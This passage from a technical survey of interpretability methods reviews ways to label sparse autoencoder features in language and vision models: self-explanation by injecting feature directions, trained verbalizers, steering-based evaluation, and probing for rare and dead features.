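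The researchers checked the explainer against human readers on 191 texts from 25 features. The first reader agreed with the explainer on 90% of the texts it listed as showing an effect, and the explainer had listed 98% of the texts that reader identified. These are good results, but the readers were asked only whether each text matched the explainer's description, not whether another description would have been better or whether a random direction could have had the same effect.

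Prompts the explainer hasn't seen are a better test. Danilov and colleagues did something similar for four features that bring in the assistant as a commentator. They suspected that steering might only be corrupting the instruction to play a character, so they tried steering in longer conversations, after the character had spoken. Three of the four features still brought in the assistant.

Testing a description on new prompts and comparing the feature with random directions reveal different errors. A theme found in noise will usually disappear on new prompts. A melancholic tone caused by amplifying a random direction may well persist on new prompts, because the direction does change the text. Only a comparison with other directions can show that such an effect isn't specific to the feature.

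The final judge should also not know which texts are steered. In both main studies, the explainer knew, which encourages it to find a difference. A blind judge could read the label and two texts in random order, one steered with the feature and one with a random direction at the same KL divergence, and pick the text that better matches the label. If the label were useless, the judge would pick correctly about half the time.

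Circularity is easier to avoid when the label comes from evidence other than the steered text. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), an explainer model labeled features from their activations. GPT-5.1 then compared steered with unsteered text and rated, from 1 to 5, whether steering had changed the text's relation to the labeled concept. The explainer was not given the steered text, so it could not have fitted the label to chance patterns in it.

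A direct comparison with token-list labels would need the same precautions. The 2025 comparison didn't include labels written from steered passages, and neither Kuznetsov's nor Danilov's team tested its labels against VocabProj or TokenChange. A fair test would label the same features with each method and have a blind judge match the labels to text from new prompts.

Token lists would probably work well for features about subjects such as dogs or heavy machinery, because the promoted words name the subject. Passages should have a larger advantage over token lists for features of tone and narrative style. Among Danilov and colleagues' surviving features, tone and narrative style features outnumber concept features by 32 to 2 at layer 9 and by 66 to 42 at layer 22. But the researchers selected these features for their connection to who is speaking, so style features probably make up a smaller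 share of a model's features as a whole.

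## Asking a model to name a feature injected into it

A feature can be labeled by adding its direction to a model's activations during a prompt that asks what the direction means, and using the model's answer as the label. This is more direct than summarizing steered text, where a separate explainer has to infer the feature's effect from the text alone. The method requires no activating text, and the model that answers can be the one the feature belongs to.

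### Self-explanation

Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, used this idea to describe whole activations. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, applied it to single SAE features. They asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and began its reply with "The meaning of the word 'X' is", which left the model to finish the sentence. At layer 2, they replaced the residual stream at the position of each X with

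h_X = s · d_i

where d_i is the feature's decoder direction and s is a scale. Later positions attend to X, so the model completes the definition as if d_i were the meaning of an ordinary word.

The model's answer depends heavily on the scale of the injected feature. At low scales the model gave contradictory definitions, probably because the signal was too weak to detect. At high scales its definitions were so generic that they would fit almost any word.

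To choose a scale automatically, Kharlapenko and colleagues combined two measurements. The first, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between d_i and the layer 16 residual stream at the last token of the prompt. A high value suggests that information about the feature has reached the place where the answer begins, but the value keeps rising after the definitions have become generic. The second is the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer, which tends to rise when the model loses the feature's meaning. After normalizing both, they ranked the scales by

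w · (self-similarity) − (1 − w) · (entropy)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1.

The researchers tested the method on half of the features in a layer 6 SAE, with 32 scales per feature, leaving out features with low self-similarity. Llama 70B compared the answers with Neuronpedia's input-based labels and found that they agreed about 51% of the time with all 32 answers and 54% with the three best-ranked ones. The researchers then read 100 of the disagreements themselves. When they accepted any answer that conveyed the feature's meaning, only self-explanation was right in 33 cases and only the Neuronpedia label in 9. Under a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. The Neuronpedia labels were also a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 had written them from a few examples each.

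The two standards differ so much because the model tends to define a word without producing it. One feature fires most strongly on "compile", and the model explained the broader meaning of compiling. Another fires on words that begin with "Char", and the model's definitions included a gift (as in "charity") and something pleasant (as in "charming"). A reader could not guess the feature from these definitions. The researchers had some success with a different prompt, which told the model to repeat "X" four times.

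### Describing visual features from a blank image

Vision-language models are well suited to this method. Their vision encoder turns an image into a series of vectors, which a language model takes as input along with the text prompt. The encoder has no vocabulary to project its features onto, but the language model has already learned to describe the encoder's output.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, trained SAEs with 8,192 features on the vision encoders of Google's Gemma 3 and another model, InternVL3-14B. To label a feature, they take three steps:

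1. Give the encoder a plain white image.
2. At the SAE's layer, add the feature's direction to the vector at every image position p: h̃_p = h_p + α d_i.
3. Let the rest of the encoder and the language model run normally, and prompt the model to describe the "highlighted" element in one sentence.

They chose the strength α using 500 features that they had set aside for this purpose.

They compared this with the visual version of MaxAct, in which the same language model describes what the five most strongly activating images have in common. Either a mask hid the inactive regions of each image or a heatmap marked the active ones. A hybrid method used the same five images and also amplified the feature in the encoder.

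Ferrando and colleagues scored the labels in several ways. An image segmentation model marked the regions that fit a label, and an overlap score measured how well the marked regions matched those where the feature fired. They used CLIP, a model that places text and images in a shared space, to measure how similar the label was to the regions where the feature fired. They also had an image generator draw pictures from the label and measured how strongly the pictures activated the feature. From the same pictures they calculated an AUROC, the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. A perfect label would score 1, and chance would normally be 0.5.

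This table gives the AUROC for each SAE. In each range, the lower figure is for masks and the higher one for heatmaps.

| SAE | Steering | Top images | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle layer | 0.675 | 0.723–0.791 | 0.788–0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later layer | 0.773 | 0.782–0.857 | 0.810–0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle layer | 0.655 | 0.768–0.775 | 0.823–0.833 |

Steering comes last in every row, but all of these scores test what activates a feature, which gives top images the same advantage that MaxAct has on the input test for text. On the overlap score, steering matched masked top images in Gemma 3's middle layer (0.211 each) and beat them in the later layer (0.204 vs. 0.194).

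The hybrid result is more informative because the hybrid method uses the same five images as the top-image method, so its lead must come from amplifying the feature. A larger pool of images would probably not have closed the gap, since the top-image labels improved little once the pool exceeded about 15,000 images.

To check that the labels depended on the particular feature, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the process for 1,000 features, replacing the correct direction with either a random vector of the same length or the direction of a different feature. The AUROC was 0.691 with the correct direction, 0.439 with the random vector, and 0.448 with the other feature's direction. The average activation from generated pictures fell from 0.353 to 0.008 with either control. The controls' AUROC is probably below 0.5 because real photographs activate these features a little more than unrelated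 generated pictures do, so chance on this test is closer to 0.44. The CLIP score was 0.186 for the correct direction and 0.179 for a random vector, so it hardly separates good labels from bad ones.

This use of random directions is stricter than the one in Danilov and colleagues' study of steered text, where any consistent effect was enough to pass. Here, a label has to fit the activations of one particular feature, and the language model can't achieve that just by describing the effects of the disturbance.

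The labels also improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 12 billion and then 27 billion parameters. The researchers kept everything else fixed, so the gain came from the language model's ability to interpret and describe the encoder's output. But when they gave the models a blank image without steering, the two smaller models described white space, while the largest described a stylized bird in flight. If steering is too weak, a researcher could mistake this kind of default answer for the feature's label.

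Steering helped most with features for backgrounds. Given one feature's top images, the language model described a "bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". With the feature amplified in a blank image, the model described a dense cluster of thin branches with small, dark berries. Birds often sit on branches, so a set of top images can contain both even if the feature responds only to the branches.

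To measure this error, Ferrando and colleagues took the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap score between steering and top images. They counted how often steering gave a background label and the top-image method gave an animal label. On Gemma 3, this happened for 125 features with heatmaps and 23 with masks. (The paper gives the first figure as 47.7%, but 125 of 300 is 41.7%.) The hybrid method reduced the heatmap count only slightly, to 116, but roughly halved the mask count, to 12. These features are an extreme sample, so the error must be less common among features in general. Masks prevent most of these errors without steering, although they lower the top-image method's AUROC on Gemma 3.

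### Training a model to name features

A language model that hasn't been trained to define vectors from its own middle layers can make mistakes that are hard to spot. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Llama feature for code that handles events. At three different scales, the untrained model gave fluent definitions of it: a small hill, a device that detects an event, and a formal meeting.

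They kept the language model fixed and trained only a small adapter, which transforms the direction before injection:

f(h) = αh + b

Here α is a single number and b is a vector. The training data were pairs of directions and existing labels. After training, the model described the feature as event listener and callback function definitions, and nearly all the text written to fit its descriptions activated the feature.

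On Llama-3.3-70B, a slightly larger adapter produced labels for which 70% of the matching texts activated the feature, compared with 50% for labels of the kind it had trained on. A model can produce better labels than those it trained on because errors that differ from one label to the next partly average out. However, in a test on Llama-3.1-8B, b, which is the same for every feature, accounted on its own for about 85% of the reduction in validation loss (the error on held-out labels). When Pepper and colleagues injected a zero vector, leaving only b, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. Much of that reduction therefore probably came from learning what a label looks like.

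Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, changed the language model itself. They fine-tuned the 1B, 4B and 27B versions of Gemma 3 to turn decoder directions into labels. The prompt tells the model that it will undergo an internal intervention and ends with "The target concept is:". At the SAE's own layer, they change the residual stream at the last four positions of the formatted prompt:

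h′_s = h_s + α n̄ (d_i / ‖d_i‖)

Here n̄ is the average length of the four original vectors, and dividing d_i by its length ‖d_i‖ gives every direction a length of 1. With the default α of 0.2, the injected vector's length is always a fifth of n̄. Training changes only the layers after the injection point, so that the model produces the desired label.

Training made the answer much less sensitive to scale. The main results barely changed for α between 0.1 and 1, and became much worse only at 0.01.

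The training labels came from Neuronpedia, where language models had written them based on text that activated each feature. Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features by hand and found that 155 had no coherent pattern in their top examples. Of the other 45, only 23 had an accurate label. They therefore had a judge score each feature's examples for consistency and its label for specificity, and kept the features that scored at least 4 out of 5 on both and whose labels fitted at least 87.5% of the examples. The remaining features were enough for up to 48,000 training pairs per SAE.

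### How often the answers match existing labels

Meng and colleagues evaluated the trained models by reference agreement, the percentage of answers that a judge accepts after comparing them with the features' Neuronpedia labels. None of the tested features were in the training data. The standard test set has 1,000 features that passed the training filter. A stricter set has 1,000 features with perfect scores for consistency and specificity. A third set has 200 such features from the start of the dictionary, which the SAE's training method prioritizes.

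The best model was a 27B model trained on 48,000 pairs, with injection at layer 16. It scored 52.3% on the standard set, 56.1% on the strict set and 80.5% on the early features. Without fine-tuning, the same model scored 1.6% on the standard set, and training on 1,500 pairs raised this to 36.4%.

The next table compares the earliest and latest layers they tested, using 12,000 training pairs for each.

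| Model | Layer | Standard set | Strict set | Early features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7 | 19.6% | 14.6% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22 | 3.9% | 4.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 32.9% | 35.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29 | 11.2% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 24.5% | 20.2% | 46.0% |

Agreement rises with model size and falls sharply in late layers. Meng and colleagues suggest that injecting a feature late leaves fewer layers to turn its direction into words, though the features in each SAE also differ. Agreement may also fall because late features often concern the tokens a model is about to produce. The direction of such a feature may carry information about the output, while its Neuronpedia label describes the preceding text.

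The trained model also worked on features from an SAE it had not trained on. It scored 64.4% on the standard set for a smaller SAE from the same layer, which has about 65,000 features instead of 262,000. Both SAEs decompose the same activations, so many features in the smaller one probably closely resemble features in the larger one.

To use the 27B model on features from the smaller models, Meng and colleagues trained an adapter that predicts the 27B model's activations from a smaller model's activations on the same text. The adapter multiplies the smaller model's activation by a matrix W and adds an offset. Adding a direction d_i to that activation therefore changes the prediction by Wd_i, regardless of the offset, so they injected Wd_i into the 27B model in place of d_i. On the standard set, the 27B model scored 18.2% for features of the 1B model, slightly above the 17.6% of a 1B model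 trained on 24,000 labels for its own features. For features of the 4B model, it scored 32.8%, below the 4B model's own 37.6%.

A model could score well on these tests by repeating the label of the most similar training feature. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this for Llama-3.1-8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using a judge to rate similarity to the Neuronpedia label from 0 to 100. The fine-tuned model scored 76.2, copying the nearest training feature's label scored 58.5, and injection without fine-tuning scored 40.1 even with the best of five injection scales. The fine-tuned model must therefore have learned more than to copy labels, though copying alone achieved about three-quarters of its score.

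Reference agreement is also lenient. The judge accepts an answer that is broader or narrower than the label, or strongly associated with it, so "animals" would match the label "dogs". Leniency alone doesn't produce high scores, since the untrained model scored 1.6%, but that model's answers may not have looked like labels. Comparing the trained model's answers with the labels of other features would give a better estimate of chance agreement.

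The larger problem is that the training labels and reference answers both describe the text that activates a feature, so the score doesn't measure whether an answer describes the feature's effect on the output. The feature in the earlier example fires on business competition and promotes words about war. Its training label would be something like "competitive business", so the judge might mark the answer "war" as wrong even though it correctly identifies the effect.

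The filter adds to this problem because it requires a coherent pattern in a feature's activating text. It would remove a feature that promotes "her" and "she" but fires on assorted function words from both training and testing, even though such features stand to gain the most from an output-based label. The best agreement rates therefore apply to the minority of features that input-based methods already handle well.

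Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove an answer correct. They give examples in which the direction seems to add something to the Neuronpedia label. For a feature whose top token is always "forever", Neuronpedia's label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the model answered "forever". When they injected the directions for coffee and love together, it answered "love of coffee". These selected cases suggest that the answers depend sensibly on the injected direction, but they don't test the feature's effect on ordinary text.

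### Whether an answer counts as a downstream effect

A model's answer when asked to name an injected feature is literally an effect of that feature, because the model would have answered differently without the injection. But an output-based label should predict what a feature does in ordinary text, and an answer to a question about meaning is only one effect in one unusual setting.

The answer depends heavily on the question. When Kharlapenko and colleagues asked for the meaning of the "Char" feature, the model wrote about gifts and charm, and when they asked it to repeat the word, it came closer to the actual token. Neither prompt contains a name, so a feature that makes the model copy the last name mentioned would have nothing to copy. The model might also be able to name a concept that has little influence on its usual output.

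The route from the feature to the answer can also be artificial. Kharlapenko and colleagues injected features from layers 6 and 12 at layer 2, so the directions passed through layers that normally run before the feature appears. SAEVerbalizer injects at the correct layer, but fine-tuning has changed every layer after it. The answer therefore reflects the feature's effect on the fine-tuned model. When the 27B model describes a feature of the 1B model, the answer comes from a different network.

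The vision experiment is closest to measuring a real downstream effect, because the feature enters at its own layer, the later layers are unchanged, and describing images is a normal task for the model. However, a blank image with the same vector added everywhere is still far from a normal input.

Researchers also debate whether models have special access to their own internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls this the privileged access hypothesis. Li and colleagues found support for it when Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B did (76.2 to 70.3). But two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored about 77, so the advantage seems to come from having similar activations rather than from being the same model. The survey also cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better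 than they predicted that of other models.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) argues that on some tests of models that describe activations, the describing model could do as well by reading the original input text. This objection applies less to SAE features, because the model is given only the feature's direction and no such text. Even if the model isn't introspecting, its label is useful as long as it correctly predicts the feature's effect, which researchers can test directly.

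*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did so with the output test from the 2025 comparison, in which a judge matches a label to one of three sets of steered text. Its model also learns from Neuronpedia labels and injected directions. The model then writes several candidate labels for each feature, and further training favors those whose matching texts activate the feature most strongly. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the judge chose the correct set for 71% of the model's labels, compared with 63% for input-based labels by GPT-5. The model's labels beat all the input-based labels in five of the six layers in the main comparison. The exception was layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, where they scored 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

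These results are evidence that answers about an injected direction can predict steering, even when all the training feedback concerns activation. The margins are uncertain, with only 300 features per layer. On Llama-3.1-8B, a lead of 6 points over GPT-5's labels had a 95% interval from 0 to 12. He and colleagues also didn't compare their labels with VocabProj or TokenChange, which use output evidence and take little compute.

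Rewarding activation may make labels worse at describing the output. When He and colleagues increased the number of candidate labels from 2 to 10, which let them select more strongly for activation, the labels became better at producing activating text but did worse on the output test. In Gemma-2-9B, the input score stayed above 80% in the last third of the model while the output score fell to its lowest point. VocabProj's descriptions of output improve with depth, however, so projection may be the better choice for late features.

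A more direct remedy would be to train on measured effects. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues replaced some of Qwen3-8B's activations with those from another prompt, such as one about Rome instead of Paris, and trained the model to predict whether its answer would change and to what. Its predictions were exactly right 64% of the time, up from 5% before training. The experiment used whole activations rather than SAE features, but researchers could train a model the same way on the results of steering single features.

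## Labeling rare features and features that never fire

MaxAct can't label a feature without text that activates it. Output-based methods can, because a researcher can project a feature's direction or clamp its activation even if the feature never fires on its own. These methods could therefore add the most for rare and dead features, although labels for those features are also the hardest to check.

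### How much text a rare feature needs

Suppose a feature fires on a fraction f of all tokens, and a researcher runs N tokens through the model. The expected number of firings is fN. If the firings are independent, the chance of seeing none is about e^(−fN). Liu and colleagues report that, for a widely used set of Gemma-2-2B SAEs, Neuronpedia ran 36,864 excerpts of 128 tokens from The Pile, or about 4.72 million tokens.

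| How often the feature fires | Expected firings in 4.72 million tokens | Chance of no firings | Tokens for 20 expected firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100,000 tokens | 47 | Almost zero | 2 million |
| Once in 1 million | 4.7 | 0.9% | 20 million |
| Once in 10 million | 0.47 | 62% | 200 million |
| Once in 1 billion | 0.0047 | 99.5% | 20 billion |

A feature that fires once in ten million tokens will probably not appear in the scan. Collecting 20 examples of it would take about 200 million tokens, or 42 scans of this size.

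Firings also tend to cluster, which makes rare features harder to find and label. If the same feature fires ten times in each excerpt where it appears, the expected number of such excerpts in the scan is only 0.047, so the chance of finding none rises to 95%. Twenty firings would then come from about two excerpts, too few for an explainer to distinguish the feature's meaning from the excerpts' topics.

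Larger dictionaries contain more features for rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE is more likely to have a feature for a chemical element the more often that element appears in its training data. Each of their SAEs had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. By this rule, an SAE would need about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. MaxAct would need billions of tokens to label a feature for that concept.

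Many studies exclude rare features. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) required each feature to have at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, which excludes most features that fire less than once in about 133,000 tokens. They acknowledge that this may miss important features.

### Rare, absent from one dataset, or never active

If a scan of a dataset records no activations for a feature, there are three possible explanations, and the scan alone can't distinguish them. The feature may be rare, so that a larger sample of the same text would activate it. It may be dead on that dataset because the dataset lacks the right kind of text, such as a particular language or file format. Or it may be dead on any natural input, meaning that nothing people would ordinarily write can activate it.

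Definitions of "dead" often don't capture these differences. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that definition, about 2% of the features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million. The largest SAE had about 12 million live features, so the concepts at the edge of its coverage appear less than once in 12 million tokens. A feature that fired once per mention of such a concept would have more than a 40% chance of counting as dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a much looser example, an activation rate below 0.01%. A feature just under that limit would fire about 470 times in Neuronpedia's scan, enough for an ordinary MaxAct label.

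Some features really can't fire, and Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain one way this happens. Before an SAE applies its threshold, it calculates a pre-activation for each feature. Leaving out the bias terms, this is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is the feature's encoder vector, x is the model's activation, and μ is the average activation over many inputs. The first term is a constant, and only the second depends on the text. Suppose one dimension of x is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature with a weight of −0.01 on that dimension starts from −10, and normal variation can't bring it above zero. In an SAE that keeps only the k largest activations, a feature can also die with a positive pre-activation if other features always rank above it.

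Using identical settings, Simon and colleagues found that almost no features were dead in an SAE for GPT-2, but over 70% were dead in one for the protein model AlphaFold3. They could train SAEs without dead features for every language model they tried.

Their formula also shows how much a count of dead features depends on the sample. For an untrained SAE, the expected share of features whose pre-activation never rises above zero is

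Φ(−C/γ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, γ is the size of the average activation relative to the variation around it, and C grows with the number of samples. With γ = 5, the formula gives the share of features that appear dead as about 20% for 100,000 samples (C = 4.26) and 15% for 10 million (C = 5.20). About a quarter of the features that appear dead in the smaller sample would therefore fire in the larger one.

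### Reviving dead features in Gemma-2

If a feature is dead only because a dataset lacks text that activates it, its output-based label might suggest what that text is. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-2B features that Neuronpedia listed as dead, which made up as much as 29% of some SAEs. They describe a sample of 1,850 features, spread equally across layers and split equally between residual-stream and MLP SAEs.

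They built about 1,600 candidate prompts for each feature. Gemini wrote 150 sentences that should activate the feature according to its VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions. The other 1,450 prompts skipped the descriptions and used the token lists behind them. Each started with the marker that opens every text in Gemma, followed by tokens drawn from the two lists:

| Tokens after the start marker | Number of prompts |
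|---|---|
| 1 | One for each token in the lists |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | 250 |
| 5 | 200 |
| 12 | 200 |
| 25 | 100 |
| 32 | 50 |

The prompts with two or more tokens add up to 1,050, which leaves about 400 single-token prompts. The researchers used both ends of each list, since a feature might fire on a concept it suppresses. They counted a feature as revived if any prompt activated it.

The prompts revived 491 residual stream features (62%) but only 85 MLP features (9.1%). These percentages imply totals of about 792 and 934 features, which add up to 1,726 instead of 1,850, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the sample had contained 925 residual stream features, half of the 1,850, their revival rate would be 53%, still far above the MLP rate.

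Of the 576 revived features, 423 (73%) fired on the start marker plus a single token, and 70 (12%) fired on one of Gemini's sentences. If these groups don't overlap, the other 83 needed a longer string of tokens.

The paper's worked example is feature 64628 in layer 23, from a residual stream SAE. Its top projected tokens all relate to games and players, and its VocabProj label is "gaming, focusing on players, gameplay, and game mechanics". The feature activated on a prompt with the bold heading "Player Agency", followed by "Choices and consequences, branching narratives." The researchers then clamped the feature and had the model continue their usual three openings. The continuations included complaints about a game's balance, a mention of playing FIFA 22, and a group of players looking for new friends to play with. Another described a night of bowling, which fits the label only loosely.

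The label describes this effect well, but it can't accurately describe the trigger. The Pile contains plenty of text about video games, so a feature that fired on gaming in general would very likely fire somewhere in millions of tokens. The real trigger is probably much narrower. It could be the vocabulary of game design, or it could involve the format, since a bold heading followed by a list of short phrases is typical of chatbot answers and less common in a dataset from 2020. A researcher could test these possibilities by changing one thing at a time, for example by removing the bold type or by keeping the format and writing about hospitals.

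### What a revival shows

Reviving a feature proves that some input can activate it. The revival also supports the feature's label only if other prompts would have been less likely to activate the feature, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues report no control with random tokens.

The missing control matters most for the 423 features that fired on a single token. A lone token after the start marker is an unusual input that Neuronpedia's scan would have covered poorly. Even if each of the 36,864 excerpts began with the marker, at most 36,864 of Gemma's 256,000 vocabulary tokens appeared directly after it, so a feature could respond to hundreds of tokens in that position and still look dead. For example, if a feature fires on one in 400 vocabulary tokens there, at least one of 400 random tokens would activate it 63% of the time, without using VocabProj or TokenChange.

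Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, so the tokens that a feature promotes most are often also tokens that activate it. Such a token has almost no context to dilute it when it is placed right after the start marker. This is a reason to expect projected tokens to work better than random ones, which makes the result less impressive. It could also explain why revival was so much less common for MLP features, since their SAEs take as input the output of an MLP layer and not the residual stream that carries the embedding. The method might revive fewer features on a model with separate matrices, such as Llama-3.1-8B.

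The 70 revivals by written sentences are fewer but more informative. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe Neuronpedia's sample as 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. If a feature never fires in that sample, we can be 95% confident that it fires less than about once in 1.1 million tokens (the upper bound is about 3/N for a sample of N tokens). If Gemini's sentences averaged 20 tokens, each feature was tested on 3,000 tokens. At the highest plausible firing rate, we would expect about five accidental revivals among 1,726 features.

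Seventy is far above that, but Gemini's writing also differs from The Pile in style. A feature that fires on chatbot formatting might have fired on Gemini's sentences about any subject. The right control would be to run each feature on the sentences written for other features. If the gaming feature also fired on bulleted advice about gardening, its revival would not be evidence that it represents games.

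The size of the activation also matters, because the experiment counted any nonzero value. Its SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero, which removes the smallest values, but an activation just above the threshold is still weaker evidence of a trigger than one as large as those of ordinary features in the same SAE.

### Running the whole vocabulary through a short template

Liu and colleagues look for a feature's triggers with short-context token probing, which does not start from its effects on output. A researcher chooses a short template with one open slot, fills the slot with each token in the vocabulary, and records which tokens activate the feature.

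The simplest template is the start marker plus one token. Gemma-2-2B's vocabulary has 255,994 tokens, excluding six special ones, so the scan processes 511,988 token positions, about 11% of Neuronpedia's 4.72 million. A single scan can cover any number of features. It would also provide most of the control missing from the revival experiment by showing how many tokens activate a feature and whether the projected tokens rank near the top.

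Examples drawn from a corpus can miss tokens that activate a feature, as happened with one feature in layer 18. Neuronpedia had 45 activating examples for it, mostly of the English word "the". The scan found 22 tokens that activate it, none of which appeared in those examples. The strongest was "InThe", with an activation of 40.25. Others included "inthe" (29) and the Italian words "Nei" (21.75), "Nella" (17.75) and "Nel" (15.25), which all mean "in the". Related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew also activated the feature.

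The most specific label was Italian prepositional articles such as "nel" and "nella". It scored 100% both for matching prompts activating the feature and for near misses not activating it. But the label doesn't cover "InThe", the strongest trigger, or the English examples from Neuronpedia. A language model writes all the test prompts from the label, so the test can confirm that the label is right about part of a feature's behavior but miss the rest. "Words for 'in the' in several languages" would probably be a better description.

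Another layer 18 feature didn't fire on any of the 255,994 tokens in the simplest template. The agent that runs the probes then put the word "Despite" before the open slot:

| Template after the start marker | Tokens tried | Tokens that activated the feature | Highest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token alone | 255,994 | 0 | 0 |
| "Despite" and a random token | 50,000 | 4 | 7.75 |
| "Despite" and every token | 255,994 | 39 | 9.75 |

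The tokens included "soundness", "flawless" and "reassurance", so the feature may respond to a good quality that the writer is about to discount. The two full scans used the same tokens, so the difference must come from the word "Despite".

This example also shows the method's main limitation. The agent needed only one more scan once it had thought of "Despite", but without that idea, testing every pair of tokens would take about 66 billion prompts, and longer contexts would take many times more. The method can't label a feature that depends on a whole paragraph unless something else suggests the paragraph.

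Tian and colleagues provide evidence that many features need more context than a short template contains. They cut each activating example to the activating token and 10 tokens on either side, then kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of the shortened examples. This excluded 51% of features in the Gemma-2-2B SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. Probing needs only one context that activates a feature, so it wouldn't fail on all of the excluded features, but the context it finds might be unrepresentative of what activates them.

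### Finding triggers or describing effects

Liu and colleagues tested probing and Neuronpedia's examples as starting evidence for an agent that labeled 100 features and then revised its labels. Their input score combines the share of matching prompts that activate the feature with the share of near misses that don't. Labels that began from Neuronpedia's examples scored 82.1% at first and 91.4% after revision, compared with 72.7% and 88.5% for those that began from the simplest probing template.

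The remaining gap comes from missed triggers. After revision, 84.8% of matching prompts activated the feature when the evidence came from probing, compared with 91.6% when it came from Neuronpedia. Probing did slightly better on near misses, 92.6% to 91.2%. The researchers did not select these features for being rare or dead, so the comparison doesn't measure how often probing would succeed on features that lack corpus examples.

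Probing one feature required scanning 594,730 token positions, counting the first scan and an average share of the follow-up scans. That is 87% fewer than Neuronpedia's scan. Probing all 100 features required 8.8 million, 86% more than Neuronpedia's, and nearly all of these came from follow-up scans for five features in layer 18.

Labeling a feature from its effects alone avoids the search for an input that triggers it, and works even if no such input exists. However, the label doesn't specify when the feature will activate. That may be acceptable for steering the model. But when the goal is to learn whether a rare feature is involved in a particular kind of request, the trigger matters more than the effect, and an effect label provides only a first guess at the trigger.

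The two approaches work best in sequence. A researcher could use VocabProj or TokenChange to get a list of related words, search a large corpus for passages that contain them, and run only those passages through the model. If a feature fires once in ten million tokens across the whole corpus but once in 10,000 tokens of text about game design, then 200,000 tokens of such text would yield about 20 examples. If the corpus has no suitable passages, the researcher could then probe the feature using the same words as context.

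### Checking a label without activation data

The usual scores don't work for a feature that never fires. Simulation scoring uses a correlation, which is undefined when every real activation is zero, and detection and fuzzing need passages that activate the feature. The input test from the 2025 comparison counts a tie as a failure, so even a perfect label fails it. Meng and colleagues can get a label from a direction alone, but they score it against an existing Neuronpedia label, which a feature that never fires doesn't have.

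Steering can still test whether the label correctly describes the feature's effect on output, because steering doesn't depend on natural activation. The blind test suggested earlier for labels written from steered text would work here too. Since the feature has no natural maximum, the clamp would be set by KL divergence.

Random directions are an especially important control for dead features. Simon and colleagues point out that a dead feature's encoder gets no training signal. If the feature was dead from the start, its decoder direction may also be close to its random starting value, but an explainer would probably still find a theme in its projected tokens. A dead feature's label is worth keeping only if it identifies the feature's steered text more reliably than labels made the same way for random directions identify theirs.

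When a label is tested on input sentences, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. A feature that didn't fire in 4.72 million tokens probably fires on fewer than one in 1.6 million, so a set of ten new 20-token sentences would activate it by chance less than once in 7,000 tries. If at least one of ten sentences written for the label activates the feature, and sentences written for other labels don't, the label has almost certainly captured something about what triggers it.

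A failure to fire is harder to interpret, since a feature can fail to fire on text that fits its meaning. Tian and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving GPT-4.1-mini a feature's activating examples, without the label, and having it write similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these texts that activate it. Among 1,347 features with highly rated labels, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. At a sensitivity of 0.2, ten well-chosen sentences would all fail to activate the feature 11% of the time. Human readers rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from real activating examples, close to the 83% for actual examples, so poor texts don't explain most of the failures. These were all fairly common features, and nobody knows whether rare ones are more or less sensitive.

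Even when no sentence makes the feature fire, its pre-activation can provide evidence about what triggers it, because the pre-activation has a value on every token, including those where the final activation is zero. If the gaming label describes the trigger correctly, sentences about games should bring the pre-activation closer to the feature's threshold than sentences about cooking do. A researcher could measure this on a few hundred sentences.

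The same measurement can help separate rare features from permanently dead ones. If the pre-activation is roughly normally distributed and its mean is five standard deviations below the threshold, the feature should fire about once in 3.5 million tokens, or about once in a billion at six standard deviations. Simon and colleagues note that real activations sometimes have heavier tails than a normal distribution, which would make such features fire more often. But if the mean is 20 standard deviations below the threshold and no relevant text brings the pre-activation noticeably closer, the feature is unlikely to fire even in a larger corpus, so its label can describe only what happens when someone turns it on manually.

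## Choosing steering features by their measured effect

To steer a model toward a subject, people usually search a list of feature labels for it and amplify the matching feature. Steering is therefore a practical way to test whether measuring a feature's effects on output is worthwhile. If it is, features chosen by their measured effects should steer better than features chosen by their labels alone.

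### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which tests a label against steered text:

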